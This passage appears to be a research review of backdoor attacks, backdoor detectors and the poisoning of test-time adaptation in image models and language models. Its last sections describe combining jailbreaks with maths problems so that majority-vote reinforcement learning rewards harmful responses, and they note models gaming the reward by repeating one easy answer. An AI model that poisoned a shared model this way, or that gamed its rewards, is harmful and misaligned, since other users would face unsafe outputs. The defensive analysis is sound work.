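The repair also worked with 50 inputs, or when only 5% of the batch carried the trigger. When the attacker used the trigger in about 1% of inputs, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and added a second detector. Attack success fell to 5.7%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 84.5%, almost 8 points below the original.

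The main experiments do not include an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could wait to use the trigger, because the method cannot learn from a trigger that nobody has used. An attacker who needs only one success may get it before the repair begins.

Repairing a shared model from its users' inputs also lets one user's inputs change other users' predictions again, which this kind of defence should prevent. The method always selects six suspicious images, even from a clean batch. When Guan and colleagues replaced the detected images with randomly chosen ones, average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.7% and the attack still succeeded 65.2% of the time. An attacker who could influence the selection might cause similar damage on purpose, so an operator should test the repaired model on trusted images before using it.

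### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers "almost never" test them against attackers who know the defence. STRIP, a detector with known weaknesses, was the second most common baseline, so the evidence for many new detectors is only that they beat STRIP.

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is one of the papers that did test adaptive attacks. It builds on TED, an earlier detector that follows an image through the network's layers and ranks, at each layer, how close it is to known images of its predicted class. A triggered image tends to start near its true class and move to the attacker's class in later layers. Attacks like those of Qi and colleagues blur this pattern, so TED-LaST compares paths separately for each class and gives more weight to the most revealing layers.

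Mo and colleagues also strengthened the attacks by making the same trigger lead to different labels for different classes of image. They report precision above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against every adaptive attack they tried. The F1 score combines precision with the share of triggered images caught. But the loss function they give for their strongest attack has no term aimed at TED-LaST's measurements, so an attacker who optimised against them might do better.

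Precision, the share of flagged inputs that contain a trigger, also depends on how common triggers are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of triggered images and 1% of clean ones. If one image in a thousand contains a trigger, only about 8% of the flagged images will be triggered.

*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to AI agents that read a screenshot, follow a written instruction and choose where to click. It replaces the instruction with others and measures how much the agent's internal state changes. It also blurs parts of the screen and looks for one with an unusually large effect. In a clean agent, the instruction should control the action. If a trigger controls the action instead, changing the instruction may have little effect, or blurring one part of the screen may have too much.

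IDEA sets its threshold from the ranked scores of clean steps, so it does not need STRIP's assumption that the scores are normally distributed. This threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% if new clean steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps. A distribution shift would break this guarantee and likewise make STRIP's threshold unreliable.

One of the five backdoors in Kou and colleagues' tests was trained to keep following changed instructions, which defeats the first check. They report that IDEA detects all five consistently, but acknowledge that it would miss a trigger that evades both checks. They also chose the form of the score after seeing these five attacks, so IDEA may perform worse on new ones.

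Some backdoors may be impossible to find by inspecting the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to leave the model statistically indistinguishable from a clean one, though the model is much simpler than a deep image classifier. The paper notes that using the backdoor repeatedly adds the same pattern to many unrelated inputs, which might show up in stored logs and give the operator evidence that the weights don't contain.

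### Would these detectors notice a trigger response induced through adaptation?

Nguyen and Nguyen's 2026 attack poisons the inputs a clean model adapts to, so that the model learns to respond to a trigger. The studies of STRIP, pruning, Test-Time Backdoor Defense, TED-LaST and IDEA report no tests on trigger responses created this way. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by when the attacker intervenes: in the training data, in the finished model's parameters or in the input at the time of use. It has no category for adaptation.

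STRIP would probably miss the response if it classified the blended copies in a separate batch, because that batch would lack the malicious images the attack relies on. Adding 100 copies to the original batch of 200 would also weaken the attack, by reducing the malicious share from a half to a third. Since every copy contains the trigger, the batch mean would shift towards it, and normalisation might remove part of its signal. A fairer test would classify the copies using batch-norm statistics saved from the victim's original batch.

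Zheng and colleagues' batch-norm score would not flag the original model, because its stored statistics come from clean training data. If the defender measured the current statistics on users' inputs instead, fog or malicious images could produce a gap between the stored and current statistics in healthy neurons, and pruning those neurons would damage a sound model. Adaptation can also destroy the evidence of a real backdoor by replacing the stored statistics. The defender should therefore compute the score before adaptation begins, using trusted images that resemble the training data.

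Classifying each input again with the original frozen model and flagging any disagreement would raise far too many false alarms for a check meant to find a rare trigger. Adaptation is useful because it changes many predictions. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error rate without an attack was 24 points below the frozen model's, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 24% of benign inputs.

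## Do the findings carry over to models without batch normalisation?

Most of the experiments described so far used convolutional image classifiers of modest size, nearly all with batch normalisation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, usually use layer normalisation instead. With layer normalisation, one user's inputs can't affect another user's predictions through shared statistics, but they can still do so through parameter updates. There is much less evidence about how much damage those updates can do in a transformer.

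### Batch and layer normalisation compared

Batch normalisation averages each channel over all the images in a batch. Layer normalisation averages over the features of a single input. If input $i$ has activations $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{id}$ at some point in the network, then

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(z_{ij}-\mu_i)^2, \qquad z_{ij}' = \gamma_j\,\frac{z_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta_j .$$

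Layer normalisation keeps images separate because it computes the mean and variance within each image. Suppose the third image in the earlier four-image example has activations of 3, 1 and 2 in three channels. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 0.67, so layer normalisation turns the 3 into (3 − 2)/0.82 = 1.22. If an attacker raises the fourth image's activation from 2 to 10, the third image's value stays at 1.22, whereas under batch normalisation it fell from 1.41 to −0.28. Group normalisation, which some convolutional networks use, also keeps images separate, because it averages over groups of channels within one image.

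In a transformer, all inputs still share the scales $\gamma_j$ and shifts $\beta_j$, which TENT can also update. If malicious inputs cause an update that lowers $\gamma_j$ from 1 to 0.9, a normalised value of 1.22 is scaled to 1.10 for every later user. The update doesn't affect users in the attacker's batch if the service classifies each batch before updating.

### Which defences still have a purpose?

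Defences that repair batch-norm statistics can't be used in models without them. These include mixed statistics, running averages of the statistics and MedBN, which Park and colleagues built into the batch-norm layer. SoTTA loses the averaged statistics that seemed to explain most of its resistance. The batch-norm score for finding backdoors can't be computed either, because the model stores no training statistics to compare.

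Entropy filters are more useful in models without batch normalisation, because excluding an input from the update stops it from affecting other users, except through any thresholds or averages that the filter computes from the stream. The filters still accept malicious inputs that the model classifies with confidence.

Averaged weights, augmented copies, random restoration and full resets should still be useful because they all limit damage done through the parameters. The best guide is Su and colleagues' work on separate poisoned batches, where augmentation removed much of the damage that remained after applying an entropy threshold. But they tested only a Wide ResNet-28, a ResNeXt-29 and a ResNet-50, and a transformer might respond differently to the same updates.

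### Attacks have to simulate the parameter update

The usual version of the Distribution Invading Attack treats the learned parameters as fixed, so the malicious pixels can affect the victim's prediction only through the batch-norm statistics. In a model without those statistics, the prediction doesn't depend on the malicious pixels, and the attack's gradient is exactly zero. A researcher who ran this version on a vision transformer would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Wu and colleagues note that an attack on a model without batch normalisation must include the parameter update.

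Their own tests of the fuller attack used batch-norm networks, so they provide little evidence about models without batch normalisation. Simulating the update, as the fuller attack does, generally changed the success rate by less than 1 percentage point and took about ten times as long as ignoring it. Ignoring the update mattered more when the update was larger. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, a fivefold increase in TENT's learning rate reduced the simpler attack's success rate from 75.7% to 52.0%.

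Freezing the statistics of an ordinary batch-norm network is a poor substitute for testing a different architecture. When Wu and colleagues kept the training statistics and adapted only the scales and shifts, every adaptation method lost its usual accuracy gain. An operator would have no reason to run such a model, so attacks on it would reveal little about useful adaptation.

### Upside-down images and group normalisation

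In an appendix, Wu and colleagues directly tested a model without batch normalisation by attacking the image-rotation task of test-time training (TTT) on a ResNet with group normalisation. If the attacker submits an image that is already upside down, its orientation after TTT rotates it no longer matches the angle that TTT uses as the label.

The attacker rotated ordinary images by 180 degrees and mixed them into batches of 200. This attack needs no gradients and no knowledge of the weights. The table compares the error it adds with the error added by the optimised attack on a batch-norm ResNet-26 using test-batch statistics.

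| Malicious inputs | TTT error without attack | TTT error with attack | Added error, TTT (points) | Added error, batch-norm network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 18.8% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 14.5% | 21.0% | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| 40 | 14.5% | 25.4% | 10.9 | 17.3 |

(The text gives the dataset as CIFAR-10-C and the table's caption as ImageNet-C. An error rate of 14.5% fits CIFAR-10-C.)

With ten malicious images, the crude attack did almost as much harm as the optimised one. The two networks and adaptation methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but removing batch normalisation clearly did not make this model safe. Wu and colleagues did not test any defence against the rotated images. The result concerns TTT's rotation task, so it can't show how easily an attacker could poison entropy minimisation in a transformer.

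### Vision transformers and prompt tuning

Wu and colleagues cite several methods that adapt vision transformers but attack none of them. Su and colleagues list the original vision transformer and CLIP among the public models whose initial weights an attacker could download, but they don't test transformers either. Other researchers may have done so, but these two papers don't show which defences would work on transformers.

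Test-time prompt tuning adapts CLIP by replacing part of its text descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", with adjustable numbers. It tunes these numbers to make CLIP's predictions for several altered copies of an image more confident. The original 2022 method resets the prompt for every image, so one user's image cannot affect the predictions for another's. A version that kept the tuned prompt for later images would allow poisoning. Because it learns by making its predictions more confident, an image it classified confidently but wrongly could mislead it, as happens with TENT.

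A limited literature search found no study of poisoned test-time prompt tuning, though one may exist. Work such as *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) addresses attacks on the image being classified, not harm to other users.

### Language models that learn from majority votes

Some language models adapt by treating their own most common answer as correct. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each question many times. The most frequent final answer $\hat{y}$ becomes the label, and each response $y_k$ earns a reward of

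$$r(y_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is } \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each response by subtracting the average reward for that question from the response's reward. If 20 of 32 responses match the majority answer, the average is 0.625, so matching responses score +0.375 and the others −0.625 before rescaling. The update then makes the matching responses more likely. If all 32 agree, every score is zero and the question has no effect, so an attacker needs questions on which the model's responses differ.

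*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone adds jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to a stream of competition mathematics problems. The tests used five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Jailbreaks made up 37.5% of the combined stream.

Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell in every case compared with ordinary TTRL. The last column covers three collections of jailbreaks.

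| Model | No adaptation | TTRL, no added prompts | TTRL, jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
| Llama 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

In 8 of the 15 combinations, the adapted model did worse than one that never adapts. All eight involved Llama models, while both Qwen models kept some of their gains. Small differences may be noise, since the problem set is small and the paper gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy without added prompts as 14.0% in one place and 11.0% in another.

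Khattar and colleagues found that the models reused stock phrases. The smallest Llama's outputs often described a question as "a classic problem" and gave the answer 0, whether or not that was right. TTRL rewards agreement among answers, which a model can produce by repeating one easy answer.

### Harmful prompts usually made the models refuse more

The effect on safety was less predictable. The next table shows how often the models gave harmful responses to jailbreaks from the JailbreakV-28k collection that they had not seen during adaptation. For the last column, the researchers added 50 harmless instructions to the stream instead of jailbreaks.

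| Model | Before adaptation | After adding jailbreaks | After adding harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 4–5% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour is already dominant. They suggest that rewarding the model for following harmless instructions also makes it more willing to follow harmful ones. An ordinary user could therefore weaken a shared model's safety by accident.

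Their results for jailbreaks fit this rule only partly. On another collection, the smallest Qwen gave harmful responses to 74% of prompts before adaptation and to none afterwards. The voting method explains this better, as the paper also says. TTRL takes the last token (a word or part of one) of each response as its answer, and refusals tend to end alike while harmful responses end differently from one another. If 20 of 64 responses are refusals with the same ending and the other 44 all have different endings, refusal wins with 20 votes.

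The researchers then designed prompts that exploit this rule. Each combined a jailbreak with a mathematics problem and told the model to answer both. A response that complies ends in a number, so if that number wins the vote, the model is also rewarded for the harmful text that precedes it. For the largest Llama model, the rate of harmful responses to unseen jailbreaks rose from about 1% to 45%, and mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%.

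The combined prompts made up the whole stream in this attack, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker who controls only a small share of it could do. The attack's success depended on which jailbreaks the prompts contained. With prompts built from a different collection, the largest Llama's harmful responses rose for about 100 training steps and then returned to their original rate. One set of combined prompts for a Qwen model didn't increase harmful responses, though the model's mathematics accuracy stopped improving.

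### The weakness of entropy filters returns

Khattar and colleagues tried one defence, which gives no reward when the majority answer isn't a number. For the smallest Qwen, this stopped ordinary jailbreaks from changing refusals or lowering accuracy. It failed on both Qwen models when the prompts also contained a mathematics problem, because the final answer was then a number. An entropy filter fails in a similar way when an attacker supplies inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

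The learning signals are also closely related. TTRL's expected reward is the probability that a response gives the majority answer, so training concentrates probability on that answer, much as entropy minimisation does. Khattar and colleagues cite two methods that are even closer to TENT, but they did not attack either. One, from 2025, combines reinforcement learning with entropy minimisation, and the other rewards the model's own confidence.

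*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority label can be wrong. The model's most common answer may be false, or a different answer may win the vote because the sample is limited. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one wrong answer 35% of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. With 64 samples, the wrong answer outnumbers the right one about 30% of the time. With 640 samples, this falls to about 7%.

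If a model answers a question wrongly more often than correctly, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. An attacker could search for such questions on a downloaded copy of the model, without altering any pixels or writing a jailbreak. This resembles the *R.I.P* attack on image classifiers, which resubmits inputs that the model already gets wrong.

A loss function that tolerates wrong labels may not help much either. Su and colleagues attacked RPL, an image method that uses such a loss with pseudo-labels. The attack raised RPL's benign error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 21.0% to 72.4%, almost as high as TENT's under the same attack.

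Several defences against harmful updates remain untested for TTRL. Khattar and colleagues turned off the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour, and they did not try averaged weights or periodic resets. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, which suggests a simpler precaution. A service could keep a separate adapter for each customer, so malicious prompts would affect only the attacker's own adapter. However, customers would no longer benefit from what the model learned from one another's questions.
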